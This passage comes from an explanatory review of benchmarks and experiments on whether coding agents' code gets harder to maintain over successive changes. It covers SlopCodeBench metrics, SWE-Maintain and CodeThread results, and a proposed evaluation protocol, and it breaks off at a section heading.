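mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12. Erosion is therefore 200 / (200 + 120) = 0.625.

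Suppose the agent cuts the large function into four pieces of 25 lines, with complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5. No function is now above the threshold, so erosion falls to zero. The functions are easier to read, but they may be just as coupled as before. If adding a language used to take four edits inside the large function, it may now take one in each piece.

The threshold also means that a small edit can change the erosion score sharply. If the large function instead had 36 lines and a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero. Adding one `if` statement would raise it to about 0.36.

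Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines.

The paper uses 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity is the fraction of lines that match a pattern, are duplicates, or both. If 60 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern, 30 are duplicates, and 10 are counted in both groups, verbosity is (60 + 30 − 10) / 200 = 0.4.

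### What happened to the programs

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Its score was 28.1% in isolation and 66.8% on the core tests alone. Across all models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

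One of the clearest examples comes from a problem called forge, a command-line program for managing computing resources. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python library to read the command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled seven options with two nearly identical branches each. It never wrote a helper function for the repeated code, so a change to how the program reads options could require seven similar edits.

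### Scores for newer models

Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark through a grant program, has a *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard that includes models released after the paper. The table shows some of the results, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
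| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

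The record strict score has risen by only three checkpoints, from 29 to 32, which is surprisingly little given how much the same generations of models have improved at other coding tasks. Agents may still struggle to extend their own programs, but some hidden tests may also demand behaviour that nobody could reliably infer from the requirements. A single such test can make an agent fail that checkpoint and, because the test is reused as a regression test, every later checkpoint of the problem. Orlanski and colleagues used trial runs to find and fix ambiguous tests, but they report no human scores, which would help settle the question.

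More reasoning seems to produce tidier code without making it much more correct. Opus 5.5 had much lower erosion at extra high effort than at medium, but it passed three fewer checkpoints and cost about four times as much.

The verbosity figures need some caution. Snorkel AI describes 341 patterns, far more than the paper does, even though the older models' scores haven't changed. It also reports a flagged-line share of 0.826 for GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort, which is impossible if flagged and duplicated lines together make up only 0.158 of the code.

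### Is the comparison with human code fair?

Orlanski and colleagues computed the same metrics for 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 randomly chosen commits from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rises over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rises over time | 75.5% | 68% |
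| Growth in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in average levels is large. Only 18 of the 473 human repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The age or popularity of the human projects probably doesn't explain the difference. Repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an average erosion of 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 for those with at least 10,000.

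But the agents were writing small command-line tools and web services from scratch, while the repositories include large libraries and frameworks that people have revised for years. The agents' instructions also didn't ask for clean code. Orlanski and colleagues based the verbosity patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the metric may miss people's typical bad habits.

The growth rates are even harder to compare. Adding code with an erosion of 0.68 to a program with an erosion of 0.34 raises the program's erosion by 0.11 if the new code makes up a third of the combined mass, but by less than 0.002 if it makes up 0.5%. Each checkpoint adds a major feature to a small program, so erosion can change quickly even if the new code is no worse than what a person would add. On the other hand, months of work can separate two sampled commits in a human repository, which would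 make the human growth rate look faster. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Verbosity also rose in most human repositories, so this tendency is not unique to agents. The 53% figure for erosion comes from only 196 of the 473 repositories.

The metrics can also penalize deliberate design choices. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, about the same as the average agent program, because it keeps a separate implementation for each model family. This lets developers change one family without breaking the others, but a fix that applies to all of them takes many edits.

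A fairer comparison would give developers the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time.

### Does erosion predict later trouble?

If erosion measures how hard a program is to extend, agents should do worse at the next checkpoint when erosion is high. Orlanski and colleagues tested this in an appendix by correlating several metrics with the pass rate and cost at the next checkpoint.

| Metric at the current checkpoint | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
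|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average complexity | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |

Erosion is almost unrelated to whether the agent passes the next tests. It accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost (0.167² ≈ 0.03), compared with about 25% for lines of code. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length doesn't help much. The best of nine versions of the formula had a correlation of −0.14 with the pass rate, still weaker than the line count's.

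The four-company study of maintenance work similarly found that file size predicted effort slightly better than twelve code smells did. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 pull requests written by agents and could not separate the effect of a code-quality score from that of the size of the files the agents had to read.

These correlations don't prove that structure is unimportant, because longer programs tend to come from harder problems and later checkpoints, which would cost more anyway. Bad design may also cause some of the extra length, as in the forge example. A better test would compare different agents' programs at the same checkpoint of the same problem, since they all face the same next request. For now, erosion describes how the code looks, and there is little reason to use it to predict what the next change will cost.

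### Can better instructions stop the decline?

Orlanski and colleagues repeated the benchmark with two other sets of instructions. The "anti-slop" version tells the agent to avoid things like huge functions, deep nesting and unnecessary checks. The "plan-first" version tells it to plan before coding, write a simple solution and then refactor it.

| Model | Erosion, plain | Erosion, anti-slop | Erosion, plan-first | Strict, plain | Strict, anti-slop | Strict, plan-first |
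|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Agents wrote cleaner code from the start with either set of instructions, but the code generally still got worse at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem when it had the anti-slop instructions. The new instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

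With the anti-slop instructions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower average erosion than the human repositories. So a good part of the difference between agents and people probably comes from the agents' instructions. But the instructions warn against almost exactly what the metric penalizes, and an agent can follow them by splitting large functions without improving the architecture.

The experiment also gives a rough test of whether erosion causes failure. GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half, but its strict score also fell, by 11 checkpoints under the anti-slop instructions. If erosion were a major cause of later failures, the score should have risen. The drop in score may be partly due to chance, since each condition was run only once. It may also be due to the instructions, which discourage "extra defensive checks". An agent that takes this too far could leave out error handling that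 the hidden tests require.

### Benchmarks built from real projects

Several other benchmarks carry an agent's code forward, but they start from software that people wrote.

| Benchmark | Starting code | What carries forward | What guides the agent | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | None | The agent's files | External behaviour only | Tests passed, erosion, verbosity |
| SWE-CI | Human | The agent's files | Requirements based on failing tests | Progress towards a later version |
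| SWE-Milestone | Human | The agent's files and working context | Requirements based on the human changes | New tests fixed and old tests broken |
| SWE-STEPS | Human | The agent's files and conversation | Requirements plus function and class signatures | Tests passed, complexity, technical debt |

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories. The versions in each pair are an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart. An "architect" agent checks which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

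Progress *a* is the share of the gap between the two versions that the agents have closed. If the earlier version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 150, a program that passes 130 has *a* = 30/50 = 0.6. If the program passes fewer tests than it did at the start, *a* is negative. EvoScore then averages progress over *N* rounds:

EvoScore = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ), where *n* = *N*.

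When γ is 1, every round counts equally, and a higher γ gives more weight to later rounds. Suppose one agent's progress is 0.6 in each of three rounds and another's is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the first agent scores higher, 0.60 to 0.57. With γ = 2, the second scores higher, 0.71 to 0.60.

Chen and colleagues argue that this rewards agents whose early work makes later changes easier. It may, but it also rewards any agent that starts slowly and catches up, whatever the reason. In their results, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose in the rankings as γ increased, while those from MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek fell. These shifts could reflect differences in code design, or only the order in which the agents tackled the requirements.

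Most of the 20 models broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in fewer than half. These regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the models, but that is weak evidence of decline, since 12 out of 20 is about what chance would produce.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code for solved tasks with the human versions. Agents changed fewer lines, but all 20 models scored worse on the Maintainability Index. They think people used the extra lines to build better abstractions, which is plausible and would fit with agents adding code to existing functions instead of writing new ones. But the index mostly measures how long functions are, and the human commits may also include work that the tests don't cover.

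*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. The benchmark, originally called *EvoClaw*, groups the commits of seven repositories into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work. Agents attempted the same milestones both in sequence, building on their own earlier code, and separately, starting each time from the correct human code.

The score combines recall, the share of required tests that the agent fixes, with precision, which falls as the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

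precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Agents scored over 80% on milestones attempted separately but at most 38% on the same milestones in sequence, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. The largest drop was in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

However, the score is very sensitive to regressions. A typical milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that must keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 100 others, or 1.6% of the existing tests, has a precision of 18/118 = 15% and a score of only 26%. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features throughout the sequence, but unrepaired regressions accumulated and held their scores down.

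In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) present SWE-STEPS, which contains 168 chains of 3 to 11 pull requests from six Python repositories. They found that testing each pull request separately, starting from clean code, can overstate success by as much as 20 percentage points. Even when agents passed the tests, their code had higher cognitive complexity and more technical debt than the human versions, as measured by SonarQube. But the agents were given the names and signatures of the functions and classes that the human developers had changed, so much of the design was already decided. Only 48.7% of the chains include pull requests that depend on one another.

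*MaintainCoder*, by Wang, Ling and colleagues, also studies code whose requirements change. Orlanski and colleagues group it with earlier work in which the effects of an agent's decisions can't build up over many steps, for example because each step starts from clean code or each modification stands alone. *MaintainCoder* is therefore better suited to testing whether code can accommodate a change than whether an agent's code gets worse as the agent keeps extending it.

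### Why do later steps fail?

A falling pass rate can have at least three causes: the design makes changes harder, bugs from earlier steps remain, or the later requests are more difficult. Most of these benchmarks can't separate them.

Bugs alone can make pass rates fall steeply, even if an agent's design never gets worse. If an agent has an 80% chance of meeting each new set of requirements without a mistake, and never repairs its earlier mistakes, it passes a strict test 80% of the time at the first checkpoint but only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time at the fifth. SlopCodeBench's agents never see the tests, so they often can't tell there is something to repair.

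The isolated and core scores leave out the old tests, which removes part of this problem. But a new feature can still fail because it relies on a buggy old function. The requests also become harder. In the code-search problem, matching code by its structure at step 3 is much harder than searching for exact text at step 1, even in a perfectly designed program.

SWE-Milestone removes the difference in difficulty but not the other two differences. In 17% of the recorded error events, a logic error had prevented later tests from running. Deng and colleagues had a language model sort the original faults into buggy logic, missing parts and unnecessary changes that broke something. Buggy logic accounted for about 57% of the events. None of these categories covers bad design, so the analysis can't show how often bad design led to the bugs.

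Results from another benchmark suggest that many bugs would remain even if SlopCodeBench's agents saw their test results. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models feedback when their work didn't meet the stated requirements. The best model completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks, but across all models, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions. The failed stages were presumably the harder ones, so this figure may understate how often agents can fix bugs in general.

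One way to separate these causes is to keep the request and tests the same and vary only the starting code. To measure the effect of design, the starting programs would all have to pass every earlier test and differ only in structure. SlopCodeBench's runs provide few such programs because agents rarely pass every test, and those that do are probably working on the easier problems.

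## Is agent-written code harder to change than human-written code?

Two experiments from 2026 gave agents the same change requests and tests, and varied only whether a human or an agent had written the existing code. In both, the agents' success rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower when they built on agent-written code. Undetected faults and small changes in behaviour seem to explain more of this loss than bad structure does, although neither experiment gave structure much chance to matter. A randomised experiment with human maintainers found no clear difference, but it was small and tested code that people had written with AI assistants, not code from autonomous agents.

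### Rewriting functions, then building on them

Patel and colleagues, whose finding about static metrics came up earlier, call their method CodeThread. It turns one benchmark task into two:

1. The researchers take a task, such as one from SWE-bench Verified, and empty the functions it concerns. They keep each function's signature, which is its name, inputs and declared output.
2. A language model writes a description of the missing code, and an agent fills the functions in again.
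3. The researchers keep this rewrite only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the task's issue.
4. The same agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own rewrite.

The table shows how much the resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent started from the rewrite. It covers the 406 tasks for which all four models produced a usable rewrite. The bottom row and every task count except the 16 are calculated from the published percentages.

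| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The average loss is 5.5 points, but it varies a lot between models. GPT-5 resolved the same number of tasks from its own rewrites as from the human code. Some of the most striking figures are based on very few tasks. On FeatBench, Claude's gain is one task and GPT-5's loss is two. GLM's loss on SWE-Bench Pro is much better supported, at 34 tasks out of 259.

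*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* appears to describe a version of the same experiment. Its abstract says that agent-written code "consistently" leads to more failures, but "consistently" is too strong for these results, since four of the 16 comparisons show no loss.

Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once. An agent that tries the same task twice from the same code will sometimes succeed once and fail once, so some of the differences must be due to chance. Across all the pairs, including tasks that not every model shared, 454 had different outcomes. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 292 of these (64.3%) and only on the agent code in 162 (35.7%). Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if authorship made no difference. But many of the 454 differences are probably due to chance, and only the excess of about 130 successes on the human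 code needs explaining.

### What the failures had in common

To find out why the human code did better, Patel and colleagues ran a regression on the 405 differing outcomes with complete data. It estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human code.

The complexity and length of the inherited code had little relation to the outcome. The odds ratios for four static metrics were all between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect. The clearest predictor was a change in how the inherited code checked inputs or handled errors, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

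An invented example shows how such a change can do harm. A function reads a time limit from a settings file. If the setting is missing, the human version raises an error, while the agent's version uses 30 seconds. Both pass the existing tests, which always supply the setting. Later, someone files an issue requesting a warning to users when settings are missing. The obvious fix is to catch the error and print a warning, but the agent's version never raises the error, so the warning never appears.

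A language model labeled the rewrites by whether they had changed in this way. A person checked 50 of the labels and found 48 correct on this distinction, but had seen the model's answers first. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

The regression leaves most of the variation unexplained. Patel and colleagues also had a language model examine 262 cases where the agent had succeeded only on the human code and the rewrite differed in more than style. The model traced the failing test to the changed behaviour in 54 of them (20.6%). If chance accounts for many of the other failures, those 54 could be up to two fifths of the excess failures that need explaining.

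Agents also did worse when their follow-up change added more lines to the agent code than to the human code (odds ratio 1.88). This could be because the agent code was harder to extend, or equally because agents write more code when they are struggling.

### What CodeThread can't test

Fixed signatures remove most architectural choice. The agent can't merge two functions, move a responsibility to another module or change how the parts communicate. The description it receives narrows the choice further. The one published example lists the errors to raise and gives four numbered steps for writing the function. The two versions of a function therefore had little room to differ in structure, so it isn't surprising that complexity metrics explained nothing. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a sizeable effect in either direction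 is still possible.

The generated descriptions may cause some of the changed behaviour. If a description mentions an error that the original code never raised, an agent that follows the description will write code that raises it, and the experiment will count the result against agent-written code.

The filter in step 3 may also be unfair to agents. The human code always contains the problem that the issue describes. If an agent rewrites the function without that problem, the experiment discards the rewrite, even though it may be the better code. Patel and colleagues say the filter keeps a large majority of the tasks, but their tables show 704 of 1,377 for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5. The filter also removes failed rewrites, which helps the agents, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

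Results on refactoring tasks weakly suggest that design matters. The average loss was 8.2 points on 70 refactoring tasks, compared with 4.1 points on 210 bug fixes. But GPT-5 did slightly better on the refactoring tasks when it started from its own code, and 70 tasks are too few to conclude much from the difference.

### Three changes in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode contains three real changes from a project's history, in their original order.

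The agent gets a short instruction, typically 24 words, and decides how to make the first change. It then attempts the second change twice, once on top of the developers' first change and once on top of its own. It does the same for the third change, building on the first two. The agent never sees the tests, and it starts each change in a new session with no memory of the last one.

Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash), in 1,996 paired attempts at later changes. On average, agents solved about 46% of the later tasks when starting from the developers' code and 40% when starting from their own. They did better with the developers' code in all ten combinations of system and model. The average gap was 5.6 points, and it grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

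SWE-Maintain includes a check for chance differences that CodeThread lacks. Both runs start the first change from identical code, so any difference in their results on that change must be due to chance. That difference was 1.8 points in the agents' favour, so chance is unlikely to explain their later losses.

Building on their own code doesn't seem to take agents much extra effort. On the 325 later changes that agents completed from both starting points without breaking earlier work, they used about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when they started from their own code.

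### Is the cost hidden breakage?

Pan and colleagues then split the later changes by whether the agent's code already failed tests from earlier in the episode. It failed them in 1,349 of 1,996 cases, about two-thirds. The table shows the effect of starting from the agent's code in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| State of the agent's code at the start | Cases | Solves the new task | Solves it and passes all earlier tests |
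|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes earlier tests, and the new task isn't already done | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

About nine-tenths of the lost tasks came from cases where the inherited code was already failing. Only 1.9% of the changes that started from failing code ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed its earlier tests, there was no clear loss. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests, not code that is harder to maintain.

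One of their cases shows how a fault can spread. The agent had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from a text string. It dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task asked for another part of the program to accept strings. When the agent started from its own code, it found and copied its earlier method and failed again, but when it started from the developers' code, it used their method and passed.

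"Hidden breakage" is a slightly misleading name for these failures. The agents' first changes passed their own tests only 43% of the time on average, so much of what the agents inherited was work they had never finished correctly. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step. A team that ran its tests and reviewed each change would catch many of these failures before anyone built on them. Another 26% of the failing cases involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, some of which may only mean that the agent chose a different interface from the developers. But interface differences can't fully explain the loss on the new task, which was still 4.4 points when the inherited failures were only wrong results.

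### How much does this say about design?

Pan and colleagues say their results rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point once the inherited code passes its tests, but this is true only of the stricter measure in the last column. For solving the new task, the interval still includes a loss of 3.8 points, which is most of the overall loss.

The 619 cases are also a selected group, because they include only agent code that worked. An agent that organises code badly is probably also more likely to break it, so excluding the broken code may exclude much of the badly designed code too. By the third change, poor design can even be the cause of the breakage. If an awkward first change leads the agent to make a mistake in the second, the analysis attributes the later loss to failing tests rather than to the design that caused them.

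Three changes are also a short history. In the code-search problem from SlopCodeBench, hard-coding Python causes little trouble at first and becomes a nuisance only as more languages are added. SWE-Maintain's changes are also small, and few would make anyone redesign a program. The developers' versions typically touch one file and 17 lines, in repositories with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and more than a quarter of the later changes are unrelated to the earlier ones.

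Another case looks much more like a design problem. An agent had to make a scheduling library work in Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next. By the third change, the file contained other code that used `xrange`, and 8 of the 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

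The developers' version follows Parnas's principle on a very small scale, since it confines the change in Python to a single definition. But the developers wrote the other code knowing that their definition existed, an advantage an agent could not have had. It is also unclear how this other code got into the agent's version, because the benchmark is supposed to leave out changes that aren't part of the episode.

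Pan and colleagues looked for structural features of the earlier changes that predicted later trouble. They found none, but they had only 36 cases in which an agent failed when starting from its own passing code and succeeded when starting from the developers'. Simpler code was associated with more of the opposite cases, where the agent succeeded only when starting from its own code. One such result among 24 could easily be luck, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that structure is irrelevant.

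CodeThread found a loss of 5.5 points even though every rewrite passed the existing tests, whereas SWE-Maintain found a loss of about one point in similar circumstances. The most likely reason for the difference is that CodeThread's follow-up issue always concerns the functions the agent has just rewritten, so any odd behaviour in them directly interferes with the follow-up work. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that agents' earlier mistakes, including ones the tests didn't catch, hurt their later work. They are much weaker evidence that architecture doesn't matter, because they hardly varied it.

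### When a person takes over the code

Patel and colleagues didn't test people working on agent-written code, because they would have needed to recruit many developers. The closest experiment is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), in which 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, completed their tasks.

In the first phase, developers produced 76 solutions by adding a feature to RecipeFinder, a Java web application with about 2,500 lines of code. About half came from developers who used an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. In effect, the first group made recipes searchable by time, and the second made them searchable by cost.

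| Result of the second phase | Started from AI-assisted code (40 people) | Started from unassisted code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average Code Health (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The AI-assisted code took 37 minutes less to extend, but the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. Borg and colleagues had aimed for at least 128 people in this phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The experiment makes a large disadvantage for AI-assisted code unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

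The times are also only a rough measure of how hard the code was to change. About half the participants didn't finish in one sitting, so the researchers asked them to estimate their hours. Many were new to the Java tools or had trouble setting them up. One participant needed less than five minutes for the code changes but reported an hour and a half in total. If setup and learning take most of the time, even a considerable difference in the code would be hard to see.

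Borg and colleagues randomly assigned developers only in the second phase. They chose the AI group from developers who preferred to work with AI, and that group contained more Java beginners, so the comparison is between two kinds of developer as well as two ways of writing code. After adjusting for skill in a statistical model, they still found no clear effect on time, with a range from 46% faster to 33% slower when the first developer was a habitual AI user.

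Developers without AI moved functions between classes about nine times as often on average as developers with AI, although most people in both groups never did it. In the second phase, 55% of the people who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complicated function more complex, compared with 31% of those who inherited code written without AI. They usually did this by adding a branch to the search function to handle cost. These are two comparisons out of many, but they fit the forge example from SlopCodeBench, where the agent kept adding branches to its main function.

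The assistants in this experiment date from late 2024. GitHub Copilot was the most popular, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. They also say that studying architecture requires a larger system than RecipeFinder. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that AI assistance didn't make small Java programs much harder for the next developer to change, but very weak evidence about a large program that an agent wrote by itself.

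Records from real projects include much more code by autonomous agents, but findings conflict on how much maintenance it needs. Xia and Miller reported a higher rate of bug fixes for agent code, which would fit the idea that agents leave hidden faults rather than awkward structure, but that result depends on how researchers classify bug fixes. In project records, the later requests also differ as well as the code, a problem that the two experiments with agents were designed to avoid.

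### Do people and agents need the same design?

A design that helps one maintainer can hinder another. Arisholm and Sjøberg showed this in *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software* (2004), where 99 professional consultants and 59 students made changes to one of two Java designs. In the centralised design, one class makes most of the decisions. In the delegated design, many small classes each handle their own part. In a program for a coffee machine, for example, one controller could manage every step, or each drink object could store its own recipe and each ingredient object could store which dispenser it uses.

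Which design was easier to maintain depended on the developer's experience. Experts favoured the delegated design, and senior consultants worked faster with it, but junior consultants and undergraduates had serious trouble understanding it and did far better with the centralised one.

It's unclear which group an agent resembles. An agent can open dozens of small classes in the time a person needs to read one, which should make delegation less of a burden. But it often starts with no memory of the program, like a newcomer, and may overlook a class it needs to read. Nobody appears to have repeated Arisholm and Sjøberg's experiment with agents.

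There is some evidence that agents benefit from code that people find easy to read. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to refactor 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, then ran the contest's tests to see whether the programs still worked. Code with a Code Health score of at least 9 was 15–30% less likely to break. For example, if a model broke 40% of the programs scoring below 9, it would break about 28–34% of those scoring 9 or above.

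Borg and colleagues used only programs of 60 to 120 lines, so size can't explain much of the difference, though it can in many other studies. Code Health also predicted breakage better than the number of lines did. But contest problems that need tangled code may be harder to begin with. The models also had more to fix in the unhealthy programs, and each extra edit could break something. A study would address both objections if it gave each model a clean and a messy solution to the same problem and asked for the same small change to both. Two of the researchers work at CodeScene, which sells Code Health.

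People and models may not have difficulty with exactly the same code. In the same study, Borg and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each successive piece of a text, was essentially unrelated to Code Health. A program can therefore be easy for a model to predict and still be unpleasant for a person to read. The programs were all single short files, so the study can't show whether agents need the same architecture as people.

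*BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) measures how easily an agent can recover the intentions behind a whole repository. One agent, the builder, receives a specification and writes either a small database or a web framework. Another, the finder, gets the code without the specification and answers 15 multiple-choice questions about it, such as how the web framework arranges the components that process each request.

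Accuracy was useless for comparing the repositories because finders got 97.2% of the answers right without seeing any code and 96.7% with it. They could guess what a sensible database or web framework would do. Seeing the code helped much more in a small check without answer options, where 38 of 48 answers were right with the code and 13 of 48 without it.

Lin therefore compared how much of each repository the finders read before they got every answer right. Among builders that used high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 wrote the repositories that needed the least reading. Finders read about 3% more of its repositories than the lowest amount for any builder on the same task, compared with 32% more for GPT-5.4 mini, the second-best builder. This could be a useful measure of how easy it is to see a design in the code, but not with questions that are so easy to guess, because an agent that already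 knows the likely answer may choose to read more or less than it needs.

Finders were also slightly better at recovering intentions from code written by models in their own family, but this result comes from only two tasks. If the effect is real, an agent extending its own code has a small advantage that a person or another company's agent would not have. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both tested agents only on code from the same model, so they may underestimate how hard agent-written code is for others to change.

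## How would one build an evaluation that deserves trust?

The most direct evaluation would let agents choose their own designs, have other agents and people change the resulting code, and record how much work the changes took. Nobody appears to have done all of this. The experiment by Patel and colleagues came close, but its fixed function signatures left little room for different designs. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) calls for a benchmark with long sequences of change requests that measures whether each change is correct and how much work it takes. Such a benchmark would be expensive, but it could show which quicker measures are good enough to use instead.

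### A protocol

An evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Write about 200 tasks that specify only what a program must do, with no function names or file layout. Describe the project and its users, so that an agent can judge what is likely to change. Include tasks where the plain design is the right one.
2. For each task, list possible changes with their probabilities, draw five at random, and seal the list before any agent starts.
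3. Have each agent write a program for every task, plus a second one from scratch for some tasks. Record how much work this took.
4. Test the programs thoroughly and let the agents fix any bugs.
5. Give the programs to several maintainers who don't know who wrote them. Agents from different companies make all five changes, each on a fresh copy of the program, and people make a sample of them.
6. Record whether each change works, whether it breaks anything else, and how much time and money it took.
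7. Before anyone sees those results, have experts compare pairs of programs for the same task, again without knowing the authors, and compute static metrics for both.
8. Test how well the expert ratings and metrics predict the recorded costs.

The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the list of changes in advance to prove that nobody later adjusted the list to favour an agent. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes it.

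Working time alone is misleading when some changes fail. Suppose an attempt at a change takes an hour in one program and succeeds 50% of the time, while an attempt at the same change in another program takes an hour and a half and succeeds 90% of the time. The second program needs less time per successful change, about 1.7 hours compared with 2, even though each attempt takes longer.

Using a fresh copy of the code for each change prevents one maintainer's poor edits from affecting the next measurement, but it misses damage that builds up over several changes. To measure that damage, maintainers could make all five changes in a row on the same copy for some of the tasks.

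### Separating bugs from bad design

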